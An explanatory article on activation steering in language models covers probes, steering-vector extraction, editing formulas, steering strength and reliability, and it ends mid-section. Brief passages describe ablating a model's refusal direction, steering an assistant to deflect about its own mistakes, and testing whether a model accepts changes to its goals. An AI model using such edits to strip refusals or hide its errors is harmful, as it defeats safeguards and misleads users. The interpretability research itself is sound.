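# Steering the Internal Representations of Language Models, and Whether Truth or Alignment Has a Single Direction

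## What does it mean to edit a transformer's internal representations?

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating this prediction. To compute the probabilities, the model first computes long lists of numbers, which researchers call its internal representations. Activation steering means changing those numbers while the model runs to change what it writes, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. Researchers usually pick one direction in the space of these numbers that they take to represent a concept, such as honesty or gender, and then either push the numbers along that direction or remove their component along it.

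If truthfulness had its own direction in a model's representations, engineers could detect a lie by measuring along it. If social bias had one, they could remove it. They could also correct a badly behaved model without retraining it. These uses depend on whether such directions exist and how cleanly they separate one concept from the rest.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of their computation in full. The short example here follows the words "The city of Paris is in" through Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta that anyone can download.

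The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here we assume that each of the six words is one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which in this model is an ordered list of 4,096 numbers. At this point, the word "in" has the same vector in every sentence.

The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "in" comes to carry something about Paris. It also has a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something new and adds it on:

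$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. An *activation* is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer, so our six words produce 192 activations, or 786,432 numbers.

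After the last layer, the model compares the final vector for "in" with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ideally, "France" gets the highest probability. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

To edit a representation, a researcher interrupts this process at a layer, say layer 16, changes the vector there, and lets the remaining layers work on the changed version. The model's weights, which were set during training, stay the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers only add to the stream, so information that enters it persists unless a later layer deletes it. A vector added at layer 16 is therefore still part of the sum at layer 32 unless something in between cancels it, which is why such a crude operation has a chance of working.

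The kind of model a researcher edits matters. A base model has learned only to continue text. A chat model is a base model trained further to act as an assistant, which usually includes refusing some requests. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi et al., 2026) studied refusal in chat models, because refusals can be steered only in a model that can refuse. It studied toxic language in base models, so that trained refusals would not affect the results.

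### Measuring along a direction

Edits target directions rather than single numbers in an activation. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, along with the weights that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. No single number therefore has special standing, although a direction that combines all 4,096 of them can still be meaningful.

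A direction is a vector of length 1. We measure how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This sum is their *dot product*, and because the direction has length 1, it is also the *projection* of the activation onto the direction. With two numbers instead of 4,096, the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If the direction stood for politeness, a text with a projection of 2 should be more polite than one with a projection of 0.5.

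*Cosine similarity* compares where two vectors point and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product divided by both lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The activation above has a length of about 2.24, so its cosine with the direction is 2/2.24, or about 0.89. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance, while a cosine near 0 is what we would expect from unrelated vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how one group took perpendicular concept vectors as a sign that the concepts were separate in the model, until others observed that random vectors are nearly perpendicular too.

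Directions for a concept have to come from somewhere, and a common source is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read the concept from activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fed Llama-3.1-8B statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of the job being to label each one true or false beforehand. They recorded the activation at the closing full stop, where attention has had the chance to gather information from the whole sentence, and subtracted the average activation. Then they fitted a vector of weights $w$ so that

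$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

came out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here $h$ is the centred activation and $\sigma$ is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe is *linear* because a dot product is all it computes before the squeezing. Poulis and colleagues call $w$ the truth direction at that layer.

They score their probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but scores the false statements higher.

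### Reading a concept is not the same as changing it

Steering changes a model's activations, typically by adding a multiple of some direction to them, whereas a probe only reads them. Ferrando and colleagues warn that a probe's success does not guarantee that steering will work. An accurate probe shows that the activations correlate with the labels, but gives no evidence that the model uses the information to produce its output.

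Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of 4,096 numbers. When the unit changes from metres to centimetres, a distance of 2 becomes 200, while a price of 50 per metre becomes 0.5 per centimetre. A steering vector is like the distance, since it gives how far to move, and a probe is like the price, since it gives how much the score rises for each step. Stretching the activation space therefore changes the two in opposite ways. Researchers who train a probe and then steer with its weights are making an extra assumption about the geometry of the space, often without stating it. This sometimes works anyway. Ferrando and colleagues cite experiments in which subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction from the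 residual stream was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment.

### Where the idea of concept directions comes from

The idea is older than the transformer. In the early 2010s, researchers trained networks to give each word one fixed vector, a *word embedding*, based on the words that appear near it in text. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues reported in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", was closest to the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" seemed to be the same as the step from "king" to "queen", which would make it a direction for gender.

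The example "king − man + woman = queen" is still the standard illustration, but it is weaker than it looks. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) showed in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the usual software excludes the three input words from the possible answers. When they removed this restriction, the answer became "king", and accuracy on the standard set of analogies fell from 0.74 to 0.21. Tal Linzen had already found in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) that the method nearly always returned one of the input words when applied literally. He also found that some analogies still succeeded when he left out part of the sum, so a good score may show only that words such as "king" and "queen" were already close together. Word arithmetic is therefore poor evidence for a gender direction in these vectors, though these results don't rule one out.

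This work gave rise to the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the hypothesis predicts that a single property has one direction, and that the projection onto it rises as the property becomes more present in the text. Lee and colleagues credit a 2022 paper on superposition with popularising the phrase, and they counted 2 new papers using it that year and 447 in 2025.

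The linear representation hypothesis is popular but imprecise. Its strong form covers every concept a network uses, which is false because models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. Its weak form covers only some concepts, which makes it nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a concept it doesn't cover. Yao and colleagues conclude that it is a family of claims rather than a single hypothesis. Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one concept and one set of test data. Their example is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The board was linearly readable, but under a description that people would not have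 tried first.

The hypothesis also has some theoretical support. A transformer's last step is a set of dot products, which favours linear structure in the vectors that enter it. But the proofs that Lee and colleagues survey apply only to the last layer. Experiments tend to find the most readable and most steerable directions in the middle of the network, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch.

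### Five tests for a clean direction

A paper that reports a direction for truth or bias may have shown any of several different things. The five tests below sort the evidence in the chapters that follow. They are not an established standard, though others have drawn up similar lists. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four criteria for calling something a model's belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity is close to the generality test below, and use is close to the causal effect test. Coherence has no counterpart here, since logical consistency doesn't apply to a direction for something like politeness.

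A *clean direction* for a concept is one that passes all five.

1. *Generality.* The direction reads the concept in every context. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements about cities and tried it on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, although the probe was almost perfect on the sentences without "not". (In the middle layers the problem went away.) Karlekar and colleagues separate two causes of such failures. The direction may have picked up something that merely went along with the concept in the training examples, or the model may really encode the concept differently in different contexts. Better data can fix the first. No single direction can fix the second.

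2. *Completeness.* The direction holds all of the concept. To check, set every activation's projection on the direction to zero, then train a fresh probe on what remains. If the new probe still finds the concept, the direction was only a part of it, as happened with gender in word embeddings.

3. *Causal effect.* Moving activations along the direction changes the model's behaviour in the way the concept would predict. Accuracy in reading, however high, does not count towards this test.

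4. *Specificity.* The edit changes nothing else. Pushing a model from "king" towards "queen" should not also push it from English towards French. This can fail even when the direction is accurate, because the model may need the concept for its other work: Ferrando and colleagues mention that erasing information about parts of speech made a model much worse at predicting text in general.

5. *Uniqueness.* No other direction does the same job. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted steering vectors for five traits in two models, using two different methods. The cosines between the two methods' vectors ran from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the steered texts scored about the same on each trait. One should read this with some care, since two vectors that both did very little would also produce matching texts. Where each vector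 demonstrably works on its own, the result is a real obstacle to calling either of them *the* direction for the trait.

### What people would do with one

Probing and steering are attractive in large part because they take little computation. Running a trained probe on an activation of Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 multiplications, while the model needs roughly eight billion to process a single token. Adding a steering vector takes about as little computation, and an engineer can undo it by leaving the vector out of the next run. Both methods require access to the model's activations, which only its developer or someone who has downloaded its weights can get.

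Which tests matter depends on the use. A lie detector has to be general, because the lies that matter will not resemble the training examples, but it doesn't need a causal effect. The same is true of one use that Karlekar and colleagues suggest, which is measuring a gender direction while a model screens résumés to check whether gender is present when it should not be. Removing the bias is harder and requires completeness, because whatever the edit leaves behind can still affect the decision. Correcting a model's behavior without retraining requires causal effect and specificity, and a developer who gets both may not care whether another vector would have worked as well. Uniqueness matters to anyone who wants to infer "this is where the model represents honesty" from "this vector makes the model sound honest".

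## How is a steering vector found and applied?

Researchers compute a direction, like (0.6, 0.8) in the politeness example, from two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without it. They then use a short formula to move activations along that direction while the model runs. The examples in this section again use two numbers instead of 4,096.

### Collecting the contrast

The simplest way to find a steering vector needs only two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) fed a model the word "Love" and then "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first to get a steering vector. When they added a multiple of this vector to the activations for the prompt "I hate you because", the model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They called the method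 activation addition.

A steering vector computed from a single pair is noisy, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition in December 2023, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The method averages the difference in activations over many *contrast pairs*, which are matched texts that differ in the concept of interest. Both texts in a pair contain the same question with two possible answers, but one ends with the answer that shows a behaviour and the other ends with the alternative. Averaging tends to cancel out other, random differences between the two texts.

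Newer studies often use examples written by the model itself. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B plays an assistant that has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each user twice, with instructions that differed only in a final line telling it either to report truthfully or to deflect.

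The negative examples shape the vector as much as the positive ones. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) contrasts 500 texts expressing a concept such as joy with either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 texts that the model wrote from an empty prompt. Subtracting the opposite texts gives a direction from misery to joy, while subtracting the empty-prompt texts gives one from neutral to joyful.

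The direction found also depends on how the training prompts are worded. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of phrasing these prompts for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Different phrasings gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, yet the vectors steered about equally well overall. Like Venkatesh and Kurapath's result, this is evidence against each behaviour having a unique steering direction, and here the extraction method stayed the same throughout.

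Researchers must also choose which tokens to record. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, took the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. Herbster and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the answer, which reduces the influence of any one word. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, averaged over every token in the text.

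### From activations to a direction

Suppose the activations for polite texts average (4, 3) and those for rude texts average (1, −1). The *difference of means* is

$$r = (4, 3) - (1, -1) = (3, 4)$$

Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. This method assumes that politeness is the only average difference between the groups. If the polite texts are also longer, the vector will point partly towards text length. The method also ignores how widely the activations scatter around their means.

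A logistic probe, the kind of classifier Poulis and colleagues trained for truth, does take scatter into account. If both groups scatter twice as widely in the first number as in the second, a gap in the first number is a weaker sign of politeness. With bell-shaped scatter and plenty of data, the probe's weights would point roughly along (0.18, 0.98) instead of (0.6, 0.8). That direction separates the groups better, but steering with it requires the extra assumption that Yao and colleagues warned about.

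In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) built one of the first methods for steering a model towards truth. They worked on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. For each head they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones, and the best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the outputs of only the heads with the most accurate probes, and tested shifting them along either the probe's weights or the difference of means.

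The choice between a probe's direction and a difference of means seems to matter more in some studies than in others. Herbster and colleagues found that the two directions were nearly the same at every layer. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Both detected the concepts equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.94, but the probes' directions were much worse for steering.

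The *first principal component*, the direction along which a set of activations varies most, can be found without labels. Using it assumes that the concept is the largest source of variation in the texts, but often the topic or the format varies more. The method also doesn't show which way along this direction politeness increases. When Wu and colleagues applied it to texts containing each concept, the AUROC was only 0.65.

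Andy Zou and colleagues partly solved this problem in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They took differences between paired activations to cancel shared content, then computed the first principal component of those differences. This raised the AUROC to 0.71 in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. Because Wu's group paired texts at random, about half of the differences were between texts of the same kind, so careful pairing might do better.

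Researchers can also find steering vectors without contrast pairs by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a *feature*, and another language model usually labels it based on texts where it is active. To steer towards politeness, researchers add the vector of the feature with that label. This assumes that politeness is a single entry in the dictionary and that the label is right.

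The labels are a serious weakness. Features that Wu and colleagues picked by label reached an AUROC of 0.70. Using labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept raised this to 0.92 but did not improve steering. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder also has separate vectors for reading and writing, which need not point the same way.

### The formulas for editing

For example, a token with activation $h = (2, 1)$ has projection $h \cdot u = 2.0$. Polite texts have an average projection of 4.8 and rude texts −0.2. The token's projection is below the midpoint of 2.3, so it lies slightly on the rude side.

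*Addition* is the edit that Turner and colleagues used, here with the difference of means as the steering vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

$\alpha$ is the steering strength. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the activation becomes (2, 1) + (1.5, 2) = (3.5, 3), and its projection rises to 4.5. The method adds the same scaled vector to every token's activation, whether or not the change is needed.

*Ablation* removes the component along the direction:

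$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Ablating $u$ gives (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of zero. Ablation doesn't require choosing a strength, and afterwards nothing in the activation distinguishes polite from rude along $u$.

Marshall and colleagues object that a projection of zero need not mean that the concept is absent or neutral. In the example, zero happens to be close to the rude average, so ablation makes every token look rather rude. Suppose that every activation lay 10 units further along $u$. The difference of means would still be (3, 4), but the average projection would be 14.8 for polite texts and 9.8 for rude ones. Ablation would set both to zero, a value that no ordinary text has. Activations in real models often lie far from the origin. When Marshall and colleagues ablated a refusal direction in the language model Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, the model produced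 strings of random characters. Karvonen and Marks found that ablating race and gender directions badly impaired Gemma 3, though it worked in two other models.

*Affine concept editing*, which Marshall and colleagues proposed as the remedy, moves the projection to a chosen value $c$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + c\,u$$

They set $c$ with a dial that runs from 0, the average for texts without the behaviour, to 1, the average for texts with it. The dial therefore fixes where a token ends up, while in plain addition $\alpha$ fixes only how far it moves. Karvonen and Marks, who wanted a model to treat job applicants alike, chose the midpoint between the groups. In the example the midpoint is 2.3, and the activation becomes (2.18, 1.24). (They also divided each entry of the difference of means by its standard deviation before using it, which takes some account of scatter.)

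*Gated steering* changes only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary $m$. Herbster and colleagues tested two versions, and both leave a token alone if its projection is already at or above $m$. *Steer to target* moves the rest to a fixed projection $s$:

$$h' = h + (s - h \cdot u)\,u \quad \text{if } h \cdot u < m$$

They set $s$ at the average of the desired group, plus an optional multiple of its standard deviation. *Steer to mirror* reflects the token across the boundary:

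$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - h \cdot u)\,u \quad \text{if } h \cdot u < m$$

The boundary is the projection at which a probe gives both groups equal odds. This example simply uses the midpoint, 2.3. The projection of the activation (2, 1) is 0.3 below the boundary, so a full reflection with $\alpha = 1$ moves the activation to (2.36, 1.48), where its projection is 0.3 above the boundary.

The edits differ most in what they do to a token that was polite to begin with, such as (4, 3):

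| Edit | (2, 1) becomes | New projection | (4, 3) becomes | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, half the difference | (3.5, 3) | 4.5 | (5.5, 5) | 7.3 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 |
| Affine editing to the midpoint | (2.18, 1.24) | 2.3 | (2.5, 1) | 2.3 |
| Steer to target, 4.8 | (3.68, 3.24) | 4.8 | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Steer to mirror | (2.36, 1.48) | 2.6 | (4, 3) | 4.8 |

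Mirroring also moves activations more the further they lie below the boundary. It moves the average rude activation, (1, −1), to the polite average, but barely moves a token just below the boundary. A gate leaves unrelated text unchanged only if that text's activations lie above the boundary. Herbster and colleagues found that in Llama-3.3-70B, tokens from ordinary prompts often fell near or below the boundary for honesty, so steering to the target altered text unrelated to honesty.

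### Which layer and which tokens

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying many. Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings at each layer in turn of GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, and counted how often the output mentioned weddings. The vector had an effect even at the first layer. The effect peaked at layer 6, where over 90% of outputs mentioned weddings, and then declined. Herbster and colleagues got the best results for honesty at layer 26 of 80 and for compassion at layer 29. Beyond layer 30, strong additions of the compassion vector made the text incoherent. Marshall and colleagues report that steering at a badly chosen layer either has no effect or produces nonsense.

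A likely reason for the pattern is that early layers have not yet computed anything as abstract as honesty, while an edit to a late layer leaves few layers after it to use the change. The rule is loose, however, and Karvonen and Marks edited every layer at once, with a separate direction for each.

The choice of tokens to steer matters because attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Turner and colleagues added their vector at only some positions in the prompt, and this still affected the output. Li and colleagues repeated their shift for each new token the model predicted. Others steer at every token in the prompt, or only at the tokens the model generates. Steering at the prompt tokens changes how the model represents the prompt as well as what it writes, which may be unwelcome if the aim is only to change the tone.

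### How strong a push?

Strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the units differ. Turner and colleagues multiplied the raw difference between two prompts, usually by less than 15. Li and colleagues measured strength in standard deviations along the direction. Herbster and colleagues defined a strength of 1 as the gap between the two groups, which is 5 in the politeness example.

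Taimeskhanov and colleagues have worked out what strength should do in a toy model. It turns a single vector for the text so far directly into next-token probabilities, with no layers in between. Each concept is a set of tokens, and training has fitted the data perfectly. Under these assumptions, adding $\alpha$ times the difference of means changes the probability of a token $z$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

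Here $M(z)$ measures how strongly the token $z$ is associated with the concept. It is the average log-probability of $z$ after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it.

In a simple example of steering towards joy, the vocabulary has three words. "Table" has $M = 0$ and a starting probability of 89%, "happy" has $M = 1$ and starts at 10%, and "ecstatic" has $M = 2$ and starts at 1%. At a strength of 2, "happy" rises to 34% and "ecstatic" to 25%. At a strength of 5, "happy" falls to 6% and "ecstatic" reaches 93%. A token's probability rises only while its $M$ is above the average for the current output, and steering keeps raising that average. Most tokens therefore rise and then fall, and only those with the highest $M$ rise throughout. The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 11% to 59% to nearly 100%, along an S-shaped curve.

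The same model gives the cost. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, is high when a model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. For small strengths it grows by

$$\Delta \text{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\text{Var}(M)$$

where the variance is an average over contexts. Halving the strength thus cuts the damage to a quarter. The formula also means that any steering at all makes the model a worse predictor of its training data. That part is nearly built in, since a model that fits its data perfectly can only get worse.

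Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that at very large steering strengths, a real transformer's output stops depending on the prompt. Transformers rescale the final vector to a standard size before computing probabilities, so mostly its direction matters. Adding 100 times the steering vector (3, 4) to (2, 1) gives (302, 401), which points almost exactly along (3, 4), and almost any other starting point would give nearly the same direction.

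They tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, using twelve concepts that included joy, evil and lying. The rise and fall of individual tokens appeared across models and concepts, as did the U-shaped loss around zero and its levelling off at large steering strengths.

The S-curve fit less well, though it held in most cases. The curves for lying were messier than those for joy, and the fit was worst in early layers. Some of the poor fit came from the language model that judged the outputs. At low steering strengths, it counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil, which made the curve rise too early. Stricter instructions removed most of this false rise.

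Wu and colleagues found a clearer exception to the theory's prediction that the probability of the target concept can only rise with steering strength. In the earlier of the two layers they tested in each Gemma model, increasing the strength made the concept more noticeable in the output at first, then less so. In the later layer, it became more noticeable more or less steadily. Strengthening a vector that has too little effect may therefore make the concept even less noticeable. Stronger steering also made the models follow instructions less well under every method they tried. The theory may not match these results because its toy model has no later layers for a large push to disrupt, and because it predicts probabilities, whereas Wu and colleagues had a judge assess finished text.

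Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The first is to find the strength at which the output degenerates or no longer depends on the prompt, and to rule out anything higher. The second is to choose, from the remaining strengths, the one whose output shows the concept most while the rise in loss stays below a set limit. This still requires a search, and the best strength varies from prompt to prompt.

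### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the angle between the activation and the direction and the activation's length. In the example, (2, 1) has a length of 2.24 and lies 27 degrees from $u$. Adding half the difference moves it to (3.5, 3), which has a length of 4.61 and lies 13 degrees from $u$. How much each changes depends on the starting point. Adding the same vector to (20, 10), which points the same way as (2, 1) but is ten times longer, turns it by less than 3 degrees.

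In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the effects of an activation's angle and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Using data on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, they trained probes on the full activations, on activations scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Scaling made almost no difference to accuracy, while the probes trained only on lengths did little better than chance. Nearly all of the information the probes could detect about these concepts is therefore in the angle.

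This seems to favour methods that rotate an activation and keep its length fixed, which several groups had already proposed. To test them, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six edits:

- plain addition
- addition followed by scaling back to the original length
- addition with a separate strength for each token, chosen to reach a given angle
- rotation to a given angle
- rotation by a fixed number of degrees
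- rotation to a given angle with a chosen change of length

One formula covers rotation to a given angle, with or without a change of length:

$$h' = \beta\,\lVert h \rVert \left(\gamma\,u + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\;w\right)$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert$ is the original length, $\gamma$ is the target cosine similarity, and $w$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $u$ that keeps the rotation in the plane of $h$ and $u$. With $\beta = 1$, the length does not change. Rotating (2, 1) to the angle it reached by addition, while keeping its original length, gives about (1.70, 1.46). This halves the angle to $u$ but raises the projection only from 2.0 to 2.18, because the projection also depends on length.

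Keeping the length fixed worked poorly for strong edits. At a target cosine of 0.7, pure rotation greatly raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and reduced general knowledge. Addition that reached the same angle but let the length grow did less harm. Increasing only the length, by raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.2, cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target concepts stayed within about 2.5 percentage points.

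Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered vector of fixed length has too little room left for everything else the model needs to represent. This is a guess, and their finding that scaling back to the original length after a plain addition made little difference complicates it. They also tested only one layer per model, three quarters of the way through, and tried no $\beta$ above 1.2. Still, a cosine of 0.7 is a very large change in a space where unrelated vectors have cosines near zero, so fixed length may rarely cause this problem when steering is weaker.

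### When steering is a change to the weights

Steering leaves the weights alone, but in one case a small change to them does exactly the same thing. The feed-forward part of a layer ends by multiplying its input $x$ by a matrix and, in many models, adding a constant vector called a bias:

$$\text{output} = Wx + b$$

This output goes straight into the residual stream, so adding $\alpha v$ to the stream after layer 16, for every token, has the same effect as changing that layer's bias from $b$ to $b + \alpha v$. Turner and colleagues therefore call steering vectors "virtual bias terms". A researcher could save the new bias with the other weights and share the steered model as an ordinary file. Llama models lack this bias, so the researcher would have to add it. Li and colleagues' shifts to attention heads are also constant and work the same way.

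The equivalence holds only if the same vector is added at every token. It fails for activation addition as Turner and colleagues used it, because they edited only some positions. It also fails for ablation, where the change depends on the activation, although removing the $u$ component from everything that writes to the residual stream has the same effect. Gated steering depends on a condition, which a bias cannot express. For instance, steering to the mirror amounts to adding one neuron that stays off until the projection falls below the boundary.

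Editing a stored fact is a different kind of change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by altering one matrix in a feed-forward part. Their edit has the form

$$W' = W + d\,k^\top$$

which adds $d\,(k \cdot x)$ to the output. They chose $k$ so that $k \cdot x$ is large when the layer is processing "Eiffel Tower" and close to zero for other subjects, and $d$ so that the output then leads to "Rome". The edit is meant to do nothing in a conversation about cooking. A steering bias adds its vector there too, at full strength.

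## How reliably does steering work, compared with prompting and training?

A steering vector gives every input the same push, but the effect on the output varies widely between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors made by contrastive activation addition and found that some behaviours steered well while others barely steered at all. Even vectors that worked on average shifted the output in the wrong direction for some inputs. Part of the variation came from biases unrelated to the behaviour. According to Braun, the main bias was that a vector can partly push towards a particular answer, such as "Yes" or "A", which helps only when the researcher wants that answer.

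When Tan and colleagues changed the prompts, the steering vectors often still worked, but for several concepts, reasonable changes to the wording made them fail.

### When contrast pairs disagree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is unreliable. They used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one behaviour, such as whether the model would accept a change to its goals. For each behaviour, they built a vector from 250 contrast pairs, added it at layer 13, and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured the model's pre-softmax score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its pre-softmax score for the other answer.

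Steering lowered this difference, rather than raising it, on about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and it includes questions where the shift was too small to change the model's choice. On the six behaviours where steering worked best, the average shift was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on how the training prompts were phrased, which multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 8 to 23. Even on these six, steering lowered the difference on between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions.

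The behaviours that steered well differed from those that steered badly in *directional agreement*, which is how closely the differences from individual contrast pairs line up with their average, the steering vector. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their average is (3.5, 3.5), and each has a cosine of 0.99 with it. If the differences are (3, 4) and (3, −4) instead, the second numbers cancel out and the average is (3, 0). Each cosine falls to 0.6, so the steering vector fits neither pair well.

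Braun reports that average agreement had a statistically significant rank correlation with three measures of success across the 36 behaviours: how they ranked, how large the average effect was, and how few questions moved the wrong way. With 36 data points, a coefficient of about 0.33 is enough for significance at the usual 5% level (1 would be a perfect match), so a significant correlation is not necessarily a strong one.

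The more the pairs' differences point in different directions, the more they cancel and the shorter the steering vector becomes. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. So one direction only loosely describes even the behaviours that steer best. But 500 unrelated differences would give a ratio of about 22, so the pairs for the least steerable behaviours do have something in common, though what they share may not be the behaviour itself.

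A second predictor was how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. The groups formed two distinct clusters for steerable behaviours and overlapped for the others. Probes found directions that separated the groups completely even for a behaviour that steered badly, but Braun measured this on the same 1,000 activations used to train the probes. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels, so the result does not show that the model represents the behaviour clearly and that the difference of means misses it.

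Braun warns that the evidence linking low agreement to steering failure is correlational, so low agreement may be only a symptom. One result in the thesis counts against the simplest causal explanation. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, yet the resulting vectors steered no more reliably. A likely explanation is that every pair then contains the same instruction, so part of the difference is identical by construction. Agreement that comes from the template is weak evidence about the behaviour. Measuring agreement is still an easy way to spot likely failures, since a researcher can compute it from the training pairs before steering anything. All of these findings come from one 2023 model and from single-token answers.

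Steering can also score badly when the model already shows the trait that the vector is meant to add. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sorts traits by their score from 0 to 100 before and after steering. A trait is "natural" if it starts at 70 or more and rises by at most 10 points at a steering strength of 2.5. It is "steerable" if it starts below 70 and rises by at least 10. The third category, "intractable", includes traits for which the model refuses to write the examples needed to make a vector.

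### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Most people who want a chat model to be more polite ask it to be. Developers can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training its weights further on examples of the desired output. AXBENCH, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the same task.

For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a Gemma 2 model had to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answer. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

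$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

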